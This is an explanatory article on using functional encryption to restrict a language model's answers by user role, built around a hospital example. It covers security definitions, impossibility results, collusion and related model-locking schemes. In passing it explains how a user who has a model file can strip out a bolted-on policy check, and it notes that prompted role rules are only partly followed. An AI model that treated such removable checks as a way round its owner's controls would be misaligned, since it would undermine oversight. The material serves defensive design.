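# Functional encryption for role-restricted queries to language models: what it guarantees and when it is practical

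## What is functional encryption, and what is a role-restricted query?

Functional encryption is a form of public-key encryption in which each secret key belongs to one function f. Someone who holds the key can compute f(x) from an encryption of x but learns nothing else about x. This appeals to operators who run one language model for several kinds of user. A hospital, for example, may want its assistant to answer a physician's question about a patient's medicines but return nothing when a billing clerk asks the same question. An ordinary system would check the user's role before running the model. With functional encryption, the limit would be built into the clerk's key, so the clerk could copy the ciphertexts, run any software on them, and still not get the answer.

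### Four algorithms instead of three

Ordinary public-key encryption, which Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976, uses algorithms for setup, encryption and decryption. Setup produces a public key and a secret key, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Access is all or nothing, since the key holder can read the entire message and everyone else learns at most its approximate length.

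Functional encryption adds a fourth algorithm, KeyGen, which makes restricted secret keys. The formal definition dates from 2011, when Boneh, Sahai and Waters published *Functional Encryption*. In current notation the algorithms are these:

| Algorithm | Who runs it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | the key authority | a security parameter λ | a public key pk and a master secret key msk |
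| KeyGen | the key authority | msk and a description of a function f | a functional key sk_f |
| Enc | anyone | pk and some data x | a ciphertext ct |
| Dec | the holder of sk_f | sk_f and ct | f(x) |

The security parameter is a number that sets how much work it would take to break the scheme. The key authority is whoever holds the master secret key; for a language model, that would usually be the model's owner. Ordinary public-key encryption is the special case in which the authority issues a key only for the identity function f(x) = x.

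A 2012 survey by Boneh, Sahai and Waters, also titled *Functional Encryption*, gives the example of a spam filter. The user encrypts and decrypts mail as before, but gives the mail server a functional key for a program that outputs 1 if a message is spam and 0 otherwise. The server applies the key to each encrypted message and uses the resulting bit to block or forward the message, without access to its text.

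The person encrypting needs only the public key and does not have to know who will read the data or why. A functional key also works on data encrypted before the key was issued. Once the authority issues a key, the holder can use it offline as often as they like. The authority can issue itself a key for the identity function and read everything, so everyone who encrypts data has to trust it.

If there are only a few functions and the person encrypting can compute them all, ordinary public-key encryption is enough. Boneh and colleagues note that one can set up a key pair for each function and encrypt each result separately. The ciphertext then grows with the number of functions. Functional encryption becomes interesting when there are too many functions for this approach, or when some of them are functions nobody had thought of when the data was stored.

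The phrase "nothing more about x" needs qualification because every ciphertext reveals something, usually the length of the data. The 2011 definition explicitly lists this as information anyone can learn without a key. Cryptographers found it harder to state the rest of the guarantee precisely than to write down the four algorithms.

### Identities, attributes, functions

The earliest precursor of functional encryption is identity-based encryption, which Adi Shamir proposed in 1984. Any string, such as an email address, serves as a public key, and an authority issues the matching secret key to whoever shows that the address is theirs. Boneh and Franklin, and separately Cocks, presented the first constructions in 2001. In terms of functional encryption, the encrypted data is a pair (id, m) of an identity and a message, and the key for identity id* returns m if id = id* and otherwise ⊥, the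 usual symbol for an empty result.

Sahai and Waters (2005), in *Fuzzy Identity-Based Encryption*, replaced the single string with a set of attributes. A key opens a ciphertext if their sets share at least d attributes. This tolerance for mismatches suits fingerprints and iris scans, since two scans of the same eye never match exactly. Sahai and Waters also described a second use, in which the head of a computer science department encrypts a document to everyone who is "faculty", in "systems" and on the "hiring-committee", then stores it on an untrusted server. They called this attribute-based encryption. In 2006, Goyal, Pandey, Sahai and Waters defined two versions. One puts the access policy in the ciphertext and the user's attributes in the key, and the other puts the policy in the key and the attributes in the ciphertext.

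Such a scheme must resist collusion, in which several key holders pool their keys to learn more than any of them may learn alone. Suppose a hospital issued a separate key for each attribute and encrypted a file so that opening it required both the "physician" and "cardiology" keys. A physician from oncology and a clerk from cardiology could then open the file together, though neither is allowed to read it. Sahai and Waters prevented this by building each user's key from a different random polynomial, so that pieces of different users' keys cannot be combined to decrypt a file.

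With attribute-based encryption, a key decrypts either the whole message or none of it. Functional encryption extends this by letting a key return any function of the data. Waters first used the term publicly in a 2008 talk, and "Functional Encryption: Definitions and Challenges" (2011) put identity-based encryption, attribute-based encryption and encrypted search under one definition. An attribute-based scheme could lock answers written in advance, but a key that computes a new answer from a language model requires the more general functional encryption.

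### Who computes, and who learns the result

Other techniques also compute on private data. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, classify the cryptographic ones by who does the computing and who learns the output, and the same criteria work for the others.

With fully homomorphic encryption, anyone can turn an encryption of x into an encryption of f(x), for any function f, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt the result. A spam filter built this way could attach an encrypted verdict to each message, but it could not act on the verdict because it could not read it.

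In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a function of their private inputs by exchanging messages, and they learn its output and nothing else about each other's inputs. All of them have to take part in every computation. In functional encryption, the only contact is when the authority issues the key.

Program obfuscation hides a program, whereas functional encryption hides data. The best-studied form of obfuscation, indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs of equal size and behaviour it came from. The person holding the rewritten program can run it without help on any input and learn every output. The two ideas are closely related. Functional encryption for arbitrary functions was still an open problem in 2012. *Multi-Copy Security in Quantum Cryptography and More* (2025) states the theorem that indistinguishability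 obfuscation and a basic tool called a one-way function are enough to build it.

A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The code inside it runs on the operator's machine and determines who receives the result. To prove which code is running, the chip signs a fingerprint of that code along with a fresh random number from the person checking. Users therefore have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whereas the security of functional encryption does not rely on trusted hardware.

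### What a language model computes

How hard it is to make a functional key for a language model depends on the arithmetic inside the model. Nearly all large models are transformers, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the standard design. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a large table. This vector is the token's first hidden state, and in the original 2017 transformer it had 512 numbers. The model then passes the hidden states through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, and each layer updates every hidden state. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they are the same for every user and query.

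Much of a layer's computation is multiplying hidden states by weight matrices. Each number in the result is a weighted sum. For example, a hidden state of (2, −1) and weights of (3, 5) give 3·2 + 5·(−1) = 1. The hidden state depends on the user's text, while the weights stay fixed.

Attention is the step in which information moves from one token to another, and it is the only such step. From the matrix X, which has one hidden state per row, the model computes three new matrices, the queries Q, the keys K and the values V, each by multiplying X by a weight matrix. (These queries and keys have nothing to do with a user's query or a secret key; the words are an accident of the field.) It then multiplies Q by the transpose of K to get a score for every pair of tokens, and uses the scores to mix the values:

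head = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the number of entries in a query vector. The formula leaves out a mask, which stops a token from drawing on tokens that come after it. If one token's query is (1, 2) and another's key is (3, −1), their score is 1·3 + 2·(−1) = 1. Like the weighted sum above, the score is a sum of products, but both factors in each product come from the user's text. There are also many scores to compute, since a patient record of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 by 1,000 of them in each head, and each layer runs several heads in parallel.

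The remaining steps are non-linear, so sums and fixed multipliers alone cannot produce them. Softmax uses exponentials and a division to turn scores into positive shares that add up to one. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which takes a square root. Each layer's feedforward part applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two weight matrices. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one.

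When a transformer runs unencrypted, matrix multiplications take most of the compute. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run transformers under homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation. It finds that multiplication by known weights takes relatively little compute in these systems, the products QKᵀ and softmax(·)V take more, and the non-linear steps take the most. *MOAI* (2026), one such system, also handles a product of known weights with an encrypted matrix differently from a product of two encrypted matrices. Neither paper covers functional encryption, but the same distinctions matter there. Inner-product functional encryption can compute only weighted sums of the encrypted numbers, and quadratic functional encryption can compute only sums of products of two encrypted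 numbers. Softmax is neither kind of sum, so neither scheme can compute it directly.

### Roles, and the hospital

Role-based access control is the usual way organisations decide who may do what. Administrators attach permissions to roles and assign people to roles. Users have no discretion over access, as Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn explain in *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*. The US standards institute NIST, on its page *Role Based Access Control*, traces the formal model to David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn in 1992. The model became an American national standard in 2004. When a nurse moves to the billing office, an administrator changes one role assignment instead of hundreds of file permissions.

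In a database, such a rule is exact. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, call a query compliant if every table and column it touches is on the role's list, which a short program can check. A language model has no such list and no built-in way to identify who is asking. When they put the rules into the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it refused about 71% of the requests it should have refused on one of their two test sets. Newer models may well do better, but nothing forces a model to follow the rules in its prompt.

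A role-restricted query is a query whose answer depends on the role of the person asking. The role policy P(r, q) determines whether role r may have an answer to query q. The role-gated function for r returns the model's answer to q if P(r, q) allows it, and ⊥ otherwise. The hope is to use functional encryption to give each role a functional key for its own role-gated function.

In the hospital assistant example, the hospital owns the model and would act as key authority, and the users have three roles: physician, billing clerk and researcher. US law already includes a similar requirement. Under the HIPAA privacy rule, as explained in the US health department's guidance *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, hospitals must identify which classes of staff need which categories of patient information for their jobs. They may give doctors the entire medical record as needed, and may rely on a researcher's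 own statement of what is necessary if an ethics board has supplied the paperwork.

| Role | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Which of this patient's medicines interact with warfarin? | How has her kidney function changed over the past year? | Is she behind on her payments to the hospital? |
| Billing clerk | Which procedure codes apply to her visit on 3 March? | Has the insurer approved the claim for her scan? | What did the psychiatrist write about that visit? |
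| Researcher | How many patients over 65 came back within a month of a heart attack? | What is the average stay after a hip replacement? | What are the names of the patients who came back? |

A real hospital would also limit a physician to their own patients. This example leaves that limit out so that the policy depends only on the role and the query.

Cryptographers had questions like the researcher's in mind from early on. Boneh and colleagues imagined a medical researcher with a key that can test for a link between a gene and a cancer without exposing any patient's record, and a graduate student with a narrower key that gives only averages. An average is a short formula, but the physician and the clerk want free-text answers, and the function that produces those is the whole language model.

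## What would the model owner encrypt, and what would each role's key allow?

Let M be the language model, q a user's query and D the private data that the answer draws on, such as a patient's record. The role-gated function for role r is

F_r(q, D) = M(q, D) if P(r, q) = 1, and ⊥ otherwise,

where P(r, q) is 1 if the role policy allows the query and 0 if it does not. The formula assumes that M gives one fixed answer to each input, which holds if the software always picks the most probable next token.

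An owner might want to hide the weights inside M, the data D, or the answers. Each is worth encrypting if it sits on a machine the owner does not control, but often none of them does.

### The owner's own server

Suppose the hospital keeps the weights and the records on its own server, and staff use the assistant through a browser. The login identifies the user as a billing clerk, a short program evaluates P(clerk, q), and the server either runs the model or returns nothing. The clerk receives only F_clerk(q, D), not the weights, the record or a ciphertext.

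Functional encryption would give the clerk the same text but require far more computation. It limits what people who hold ciphertexts can learn, and this clerk holds none. It would not fix a badly written policy either, because F_r contains the same P. A stolen functional key is arguably worse than a stolen password, because an administrator can disable an account in a minute but the key keeps working offline.

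Some systems attach keys to roles. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) fine-tunes a model on two versions of each example. The version with the right key is paired with the answer, and the version without it is paired with a one-line block marker. The roles are general, code and maths. Users may send any prompt, but the design assumes that they do not control a secret kept on the server. The paper accurately describes this as "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content". A hospital that trusts its server could get the same effect by checking the user's login.

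### Someone else's machine

Now suppose the hospital hires an outside company to do its billing, and the company wants to run the assistant on its own computers. Shipping the model with the check attached would not protect it, because anyone who has the file can find the check, delete it and keep M. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes this setup as a program that verifies the owner's signature on the query, then runs M if the signature is valid and returns ⊥ if it is not.

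Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, had described the same weakness a year earlier. Their example was a tool that writes descriptions of photographs, released with a smaller model that decides whether a scene is acceptable to describe. A hacker could take the program apart and run the description part alone. They proposed obfuscating the whole program so that nobody could separate the two parts. They pointed to indistinguishability obfuscation as the rigorous way to do this, but judged the methods of the time too inefficient to use.

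Data has the same problem. If the billing company stores patient records in readable form, its system administrator can open them without using the assistant, regardless of P.

### Four designs

An owner could respond in at least four ways, and each guards against different people.

| Design | Who encrypts what | Who holds keys | Who computes | Whom it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted records | The hospital encrypts records, and users encrypt their queries | Each role holds a functional key for its own F_r | The user | Users, and whoever stores the records |
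| Query tokens | The owner encrypts the weights once, then each permitted query | The owner, who gives users one token per permitted query | The user | Users who have a copy of the encrypted model |
| Locked answers | The owner encrypts finished answers under a role policy | Each user holds a key for their attributes | The owner, in advance | Whoever stores or copies the answers |
| Split layers | The user encrypts the prompt, and each machine encrypts its output for the next | Each machine holds keys for its own layers | The machines, in turn | The operators of single machines |

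**Encrypted records.** The hospital encrypts each record as it creates it, and the authority issues keys later. This is closest to the medical-research example of Boneh and colleagues.

For an assistant, F_r has two inputs that come from different people at different times. The hospital encrypts D on the day of the visit, and the clerk thinks of q three months later. An ordinary functional key works on one ciphertext, so the authority could write the query into the key and issue a new key for the function D ↦ F_r(q, D) for each query. Alternatively, the scheme could accept q and D as separate ciphertexts, which would let the hospital issue each role a single key for all its queries. *Engineering Secure AI Systems with Lattice-Based Cryptography and Large Language Models* (Trivedi, 2026) reviews such a scheme, called multi-client functional encryption, but the kind it covers is limited to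 weighted sums.

This design can expose the model's weights, because functional encryption hides the data but not the function, and the model is part of the function. In the inner-product scheme that Trivedi describes, the decryption formula takes the row of weights as an input, so the key holder has to know it. Cheng and colleagues say functional encryption hides the entire function, including the model's architecture, but that requires an additional property called function hiding. A hospital that uses a freely downloadable model to answer questions about secret records doesn't need this property, but a company whose product is the model does. So does a hospital that trained the model on its patients' notes, since the weights may encode some of them.

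**Query tokens.** Here the owner does hide the weights. The idea comes from *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2012). A garbled circuit, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s, is an encoded program that lets someone compute f(x) while learning nothing else about f or x. Every earlier construction was safe for only one input. Goldwasser and colleagues built the first reusable one and used it to develop what they call token-based obfuscation. The owner encodes the program once and hands it out. To run it on an input, the user needs a short token that only the owner can make for that input.

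Each query token is itself a functional encryption ciphertext, and only the owner can encrypt, though everyone may hold the key. With encrypted records, by contrast, anyone can encrypt and the authority restricts the keys.

This gives the owner control that a role key does not. The owner sees each query before deciding, so a change to P takes effect with the next request, without changing the encoded model. The owner can stop serving a dismissed clerk at once, cap each person's queries, charge for each query and keep a log. If the answer depends on a patient's record, the owner can put the record into the token along with the query. Since the garbled circuit hides x as well as f, the clerk's computer can compute the answer without revealing the record.

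In return, the owner has to be online to read every question. In the general scheme of Cheng and colleagues, the user sends only h(x), a short fingerprint of the query, and gets back a permission token bound to it. This lets the owner count and charge for queries but not enforce a role policy, because an owner who sees only a fingerprint cannot evaluate P(r, q). In their functional encryption variant, the user must upload the query in readable form. They suggest that the owner encrypt it inside a trusted execution environment if users object.

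Permitted answers also leak information about the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that a person who collects enough answers to randomly drawn queries can fit a copy of the model with an average squared error of at most ε. The number of answers that suffices is proportional to d/ε², where d measures how complicated the class of possible models is, so halving ε quadruples it. The proof assumes that the copier can find the best-fitting model in the class, however much computing that takes. The result is therefore a reason to cap queries, but it doesn't help much in choosing the cap.

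**Encrypted answers.** The owner can avoid computing on encrypted data by running the model first and encrypting the results with attribute-based encryption. Each night the hospital might generate procedure codes for the day's visits, encrypt them for the role "billing clerk" and put the files on the billing company's server. The company's administrator can copy the files but cannot open them without a clerk's key.

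Existing cryptography supports this design best of the four. However, it covers only questions that someone anticipated, and the access policy can itself reveal private information. Boneh and colleagues point out that the policy is public in the efficient attribute-based schemes. Anyone who sees a file encrypted under the policy "physician and psychiatry" can therefore tell that the patient has seen a psychiatrist.

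**Split layers.** Trivedi describes a version for owners who rent computing power from several strangers. The owner gives each machine functional keys for its own layers. The user encrypts the prompt. The first machine uses its keys to compute its layers' weighted sums, applies the non-linear steps, then encrypts the result for the next machine and sends it on. The last machine turns the final numbers into words, so its operator can read the answer.

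Each machine is meant to see only its own part of the work, but its keys can let it recover the whole hidden state without breaking the encryption. Suppose the hidden state is (a, b) and a machine has keys for two rows of weights, (3, 5) and (1, 2). If decryption gives 3a + 5b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, the machine can solve these equations to get a = 2 and b = −1. Trivedi shows that the same happens at full size whenever a machine's rows of weights are enough to determine the input, as they generally are for a complete projection matrix.

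The owner can hold back some rows. If a model's hidden states have 768 numbers, a machine that handles one attention head with 64 outputs cannot solve for the hidden state from those outputs. A machine that handles twelve such heads generally can, and so can twelve machines with one head each if their operators cooperate. The machines must also have access to unencrypted values to apply the non-linear steps. For early layers of a model whose weights are known, those values may be enough to reconstruct the prompt approximately.

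For a hospital, the bigger objection is that none of these keys is tied to a role. The machines hold the keys, and the clerk only encrypts a prompt. The owner would still need to apply P, either before the first machine or after the last.

### The clerk's forbidden question

The billing clerk asks the assistant what the psychiatrist wrote about a patient's visit. The policy gives P(clerk, q) = 0 for this question q. The clerk works for the outside company, on a computer the hospital does not control, and is willing to tamper with the software.

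With encrypted records, the psychiatrist's note is already on the company's disk, as part of the ciphertext of D, and the clerk has a functional key for F_clerk. The software encrypts the question q and runs Dec on the two ciphertexts and the key. Dec evaluates the policy and the model together and outputs only ⊥, because F_clerk(q, D) is ⊥. Dec has no separate policy check that the clerk could remove, because the key is for F_clerk, which includes the policy. Any other program the clerk runs on the same ciphertexts and key should reveal no more than this output.

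The hospital does not find out that this happened. The clerk can reword the question any number of times, and encryption does not ensure that P recognises every wording. If the authority instead writes each query into its own key, the clerk cannot ask the question because the authority refuses to issue the key for it.

With query tokens, the company's computer holds the encoded model but no readable weights. The software sends the question, with the clerk's login, to a token service at the hospital. The service finds that P(clerk, q) = 0 and sends no token. The clerk has the whole encoded model but cannot run it on this question. The token the clerk received this morning for the procedure codes works only for that morning's question. The hospital has a record of the attempt and can call the clerk's manager if the clerk keeps rewording the question.

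The clerk might ask a physician to share access. A query token would reveal only one answer, which is no worse than the physician reading it out over the phone. But with the functional key for F_physician, the clerk could get every answer physicians are allowed to see, for every record encrypted under that public key, and the hospital could not easily revoke the key.

### What has come of these proposals

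Cheng and colleagues wanted people to be able to download and run a model themselves while its owner controlled each use. They showed that ordinary checks fail, and proved that indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough to build such a system but that no scheme is secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries. They also compared ways to build it. Software obfuscation adds almost no overhead, but a determined engineer can undo it. Trusted hardware works if one trusts the manufacturer. They rated cryptography the most secure and least practical option, and said that functional encryption handles only a very small set of functions.

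The system that was actually built catches cheating hosts afterwards. The model is trained to give secret responses to secret prompts, called fingerprints, and inspectors then send those prompts to public services that run the model. If a host skips authorisation for a fraction α of its queries, n independent fingerprints catch it with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. For example, 50 fingerprints have a 99.5% chance of catching a host that skips authorisation 10% of the time. A model with about seven billion weights could carry around a thousand fingerprints with little loss of accuracy. Detection afterwards may well be enough to collect licence fees, but it does much less for a patient whose psychiatric notes the billing clerk has already read.

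Most later work controls who may run a model but doesn't restrict individual questions. In *CryptoTensors* (2025), the owner distributes an encrypted weight file with an access policy inside it, and authorised users decrypt the weights and run the model themselves. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the key is a small set of especially sensitive weights, without which the model is useless. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) manages keys more like functional encryption does. The owner keeps a master key, derives a separate key for each user, and can add a user without changing the deployed model. But every user's key unlocks the same list of numbers, so it controls only whether the clerk may use the model at all. A user who copied the list out of memory could pass it to anybody. *SECNEURON* (2025) goes further towards role-based restrictions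 by using attribute-based encryption to control which blocks of weights a user can decrypt.

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) put several levels of ability into one set of published weights. Their secret key is a list of swaps that rearranges about 5% of the weights. They trained a model with 650 million weights to follow instructions only in its rearranged form. Its win rate on a standard test rose from about 50% to over 85% with the key, and fell to about 15% without it. A smaller model recalled all 400 invented biographical facts with the key and none without it.

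These are clean results on small models, and in the reported experiments the lock withstood attempts to extract the hidden abilities by further training. Failed attacks are weaker evidence than a proof, though. The levels are also nested, but hospital roles are not, since the physician may not see payment questions and the clerk may not see clinical ones. Finally, the hospital most needs to protect information in its records, which change every day, while this method locks things that the model learned in training.

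Failed attacks have been poor evidence of security before. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined TaylorMLP, which replaces some of a model's published weights with a mathematical transformation of them, so that outsiders can run the model only slowly. Its designers had argued informally that nobody could recover the original weights. Yang and colleagues defined security as a game in which the attacker receives the released version and tries to recover the originals, and then showed an attack that succeeds.

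Language models can now run under encryption schemes with security proofs, but these schemes often defend against an adversary other than the restricted user. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) runs a model with eight billion weights under fully homomorphic encryption. The user holds the secret key, and the server has the weights in readable form and computes on an encrypted prompt. This protects a patient's details from a curious cloud provider, but it doesn't restrict the clerk, who can encrypt any question and decrypt the answer.

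Cheng and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement, in which the owner publishes encrypted weights, keeps the secret key, and decrypts results only for permitted queries. The owner would also need proof that a result came from the query it approved, and they put the slowdown at a thousand to a hundred thousand times. With query tokens, the user doesn't have to send the result back to the owner for decryption, because the user's computer produces a readable answer by itself. But many of the reusable garbled circuits that tokens depend on use fully homomorphic encryption internally. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026), which uses reusable circuits to block unwanted content in private messages, still lists the computation this requires as a limit on their practical use.

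## What exactly does the security definition guarantee?

Cryptographers define precisely what it means for the clerk to learn only the permitted answers by describing a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the scheme. Functional encryption has two main definitions of this kind: one based on indistinguishability, and a stronger one based on simulation, which no scheme can meet in every situation.

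### The indistinguishability game

Boneh and colleagues describe the game in their 2011 paper. The challenger secretly chooses a bit b, and the two sides proceed as follows.

1. The challenger runs Setup, keeps the master secret key and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker asks for functional keys for functions f₁, f₂ and so on. They may choose each function after seeing the earlier keys.
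3. The attacker names two messages, x₀ and x₁. Every function for which they hold a key must give the same result on both, so f(x₀) = f(x₁).
4. The challenger encrypts x_b and hands over the ciphertext.
5. The attacker may ask for more keys under the same rule, and finally outputs a guess at b.

The attacker's advantage is the gap between how often they output 1 when b is 1 and how often they output 1 when b is 0. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always guessing correctly gives 1. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows.

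Without the rule that f(x₀) must equal f(x₁), no scheme could meet the definition. An attacker holding a key for f could pick two messages with f(x₀) ≠ f(x₁), run Dec on the ciphertext and tell from the result which message was encrypted. The two messages must also have the same length, since a ciphertext's length can reveal the length of its message.

Suppose two versions of a patient's record, D₀ and D₁, differ only in the psychiatrist's note. If the clerk asks what the note says, F_clerk returns ⊥ for both, so the pair satisfies the rule and the clerk cannot tell which version the ciphertext contains. The same is true if the clerk asks about procedure codes and the model returns the same codes for both versions. But if the note influences which codes the model returns, the pair breaks the rule, and the game offers no protection for that difference. Encryption hides what the permitted answers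 leave hidden, but it does not limit what those answers reveal.

The condition is much harder to meet when the clerk's key accepts any question the clerk chooses to encrypt. D₀ and D₁ must then give the same answer to every question the policy permits, however it is worded. If their answers differ on even one permitted question, the guarantee does not cover the pair.

### A scheme that passes and leaks everything

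The rule about equal results has an awkward side effect, which Boneh and colleagues show with a one-way permutation. This is a function π that shuffles a set of values, so each output comes from exactly one input, and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, π(x) = 3ˣ mod 7 sends the numbers 1 to 6 to 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Anyone can reverse this with a short table, but nobody has published a practical way to reverse it on an ordinary computer when the 7 is replaced by a suitable thousand-digit prime.

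Suppose the authority issues a single key, for π. The key holder should learn π(x) but should not be able to work out x. A bad construction would encrypt x itself with ordinary public-key encryption and use the ordinary secret key as the functional key, which would let the holder decrypt x.

This scheme satisfies the game-based definition. An attacker who holds the key has to submit two messages with π(x₀) = π(x₁). Because π is a permutation, x₀ and x₁ must be identical, so the attacker cannot tell which one was encrypted.

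A hospital could run into this if it wants a researcher to link one patient's visits without knowing who the patient is, and so gives the researcher a key that returns π(patient number) as a pseudonym. (The numbers would have to be long and random, or the researcher could try them all.) A scheme that revealed the patient number itself would still count as secure under the game. More generally, the game is too weak whenever an output determines x and x stays hidden only because it is hard to compute. A key that returned the model's exact word probabilities would probably have this problem, since two different records would hardly ever produce identical probabilities and the attacker would have almost no valid pair to submit.

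The game works well for forbidden questions because they return ⊥ for every record. It is also good enough for attribute-based encryption. Boneh and colleagues prove that, if the hash function is modeled as ideal, any attribute-based scheme that passes the game can also meet the stronger definition with a small change. An owner who only locks finished answers can therefore get the stronger guarantee with little extra work.

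### The simulation definition

The stronger definition compares two situations. In the real one, an attacker receives the public key, functional keys for f₁ to fₙ and a ciphertext of x, and outputs whatever they can work out. In the imagined one, a program called the simulator receives the public key and the results f₁(x) to fₙ(x), but not the ciphertext. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient attacker, there is an efficient simulator whose output nobody can efficiently tell apart from the attacker's. The ciphertext then gives the attacker nothing beyond the permitted results, because the simulator does as well without it.

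The leaky scheme fails this test because the attacker can output x, while the simulator has only π(x) and would have to invert π to find x.

In the clerk's case, the simulation definition matches what most people understand by "nothing more about x". It requires that a program given only the clerk's answers could have produced anything that tampered software could extract from the record. However, researchers have proved that no scheme can always meet this definition.

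### Why no scheme can always meet it

Boneh and colleagues proved the first of these results with a counting argument for identity-based encryption, one of the simplest kinds of functional encryption. Suppose keys are 256 bits long. The attacker requests encryptions of 384 random bits to one address, looks at the ciphertexts, and only then asks for the key to that address. In the real situation, the key decrypts the ciphertexts to those 384 bits.

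The simulator has to produce fake ciphertexts before it receives the bits, which it gets only when the attacker requests the key. It then needs a 256-bit key that decrypts those ciphertexts to the right bits. The bits can form 2³⁸⁴ strings but there are only 2²⁵⁶ keys, so a suitable key exists for at most one string in 2¹²⁸. The simulator can't delay producing the ciphertexts, because the attacker first requests a key for an address computed by hashing them.

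The random oracle model offers a way round this. In it, everyone, including the attacker, must ask an imaginary oracle for hash values. The ciphertext contains the message masked with the hash of a random value r, and the simulator, which plays the oracle, chooses that hash after learning the message. Real hash functions are fixed in advance, so such a proof is good evidence that a design is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the software is secure. The counting argument also needs an unlimited number of ciphertexts. *Functional Encryption with Bounded Collusions via Multi-Party Computation* (Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wee, 2012) points this out and proves its own scheme secure for a limited number.

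*Functional Encryption: New Perspectives and Lower Bounds* (Agrawal, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2012) contains a more troubling result for an owner who plans to issue many keys. It applies even if the attacker collects every key before seeing any ciphertext. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone who does not know a secret seed. The encrypted data is the seed, and each key returns the function's output at one point, say a single bit.

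With q keys, the attacker learns q bits that look random. The simulator has those bits but not the seed, and must produce one ciphertext that makes all q keys return exactly those bits. A simulator that can do this must also succeed when the bits are truly random, since otherwise it could be used to tell the two cases apart. But a ciphertext shorter than q bits cannot store q random bits. Simulation security for arbitrary functions therefore requires ciphertexts that grow with the number of keys, even when the hash function is modelled as ideal.

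If a hospital's authority writes each query into a new key, and 500 staff each ask 20 questions a day, it would issue 10,000 keys a day. A one-megabyte ciphertext holds eight million bits. The keys' combined output would pass that size after 800 days with yes-or-no answers, and on the first day with answers of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters.

The theorem limits what the owner can prove, but it does not give the clerk a way to read the note. If the owner limits the number of keys and ciphertexts, cryptographers know how to convert a general scheme that passes the game into one that meets the simulation definition. Alternatively, the owner can issue any number of keys and rely on the game, provided they check that no secret depends on an output being hard to reverse.

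Researchers have made several attempts at a definition in between. Barbosa and Farshim, in *On the Semantic Security of Functional Encryption Schemes*, list shortcomings in the early definitions and propose a replacement. De Caro and Iovino, in *On the Power of Rewinding Simulators in Functional Encryption*, study simulators that may run the attacker again from an earlier point, and say the search for a better definition is still open.

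### The clerk and the researcher pool their keys

Both definitions let the attacker hold many keys, so both cover collusion. If the clerk and the researcher pool their keys, they should learn only what each key returns on its own.

Even that can be too much. Suppose the researcher asks how many patients with a psychiatric assessment on 3 March received a diagnosis of depression, and the answer is one. The clerk knows from the procedure codes that only one patient had such an assessment that day. Together they know her name and her diagnosis, although neither is allowed to know both. No encryption scheme can prevent this, because both answers were permitted. The hospital would have to change the policy, for example by refusing counts over very small groups.

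A scheme must prevent users from combining two keys into a third that nobody issued. Amit Sahai and Hakan Seyalioglu built a scheme in 2010 that handles any function but fails badly at this. Its ciphertext contains a garbled circuit, and a short string of bits describes each function. For every position in the string, the ciphertext holds two locked labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and a functional key unlocks one of them.

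Suppose the clerk's function is encoded as 000, the researcher's as 111 and the physician's as 010. The clerk can unlock the three labels for 0, and the researcher can unlock the three labels for 1. Together they have all six labels, so they can run the physician's function or any other.

Gorbunov and colleagues extended this one-key scheme to withstand up to q pooled keys, for any q chosen at the start. They run N independent copies and split the data among them. Suppose a record consists of the numbers 5 and 1, and a key should return only their sum. The person encrypting hides each number as the value at z = 0 of a random line, say 5 + 2z and 1 + 3z. Copy 1 receives the values at z = 1, which are 7 and 4, and copy 2 receives the values at z = 2, which are 9 and 7. Someone with keys to both copies gets the sums, 11 and 16. The line through these sums has the value 6 at z = 0, which is the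 sum of 5 and 1.

The authority gives each user keys to a random subset of the copies. If the clerk and the researcher both have keys to copy 2, they can break that copy and read 9 and 7. This gives them only one point on each line, from which they can learn nothing about the line's value at zero. The full scheme uses curves of higher degree, adds fresh randomness so that the results reveal only the value at zero, and makes N large enough that q users almost never share enough copies to recover the data. A further step extends the scheme from simple formulas to arbitrary functions by having the keys compute a garbled version of the function instead of the function itself.

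The scheme handles any function, yet needs little more than ordinary public-key encryption. However, it becomes less efficient as q grows, and q counts keys rather than people. If the authority issues a separate key for each query, one clerk could exceed a limit of 100 in a busy week. Issuing one key for each of the three roles would keep q at three, but every clerk would then hold the same key, and the hospital could not tell whose copy had leaked.

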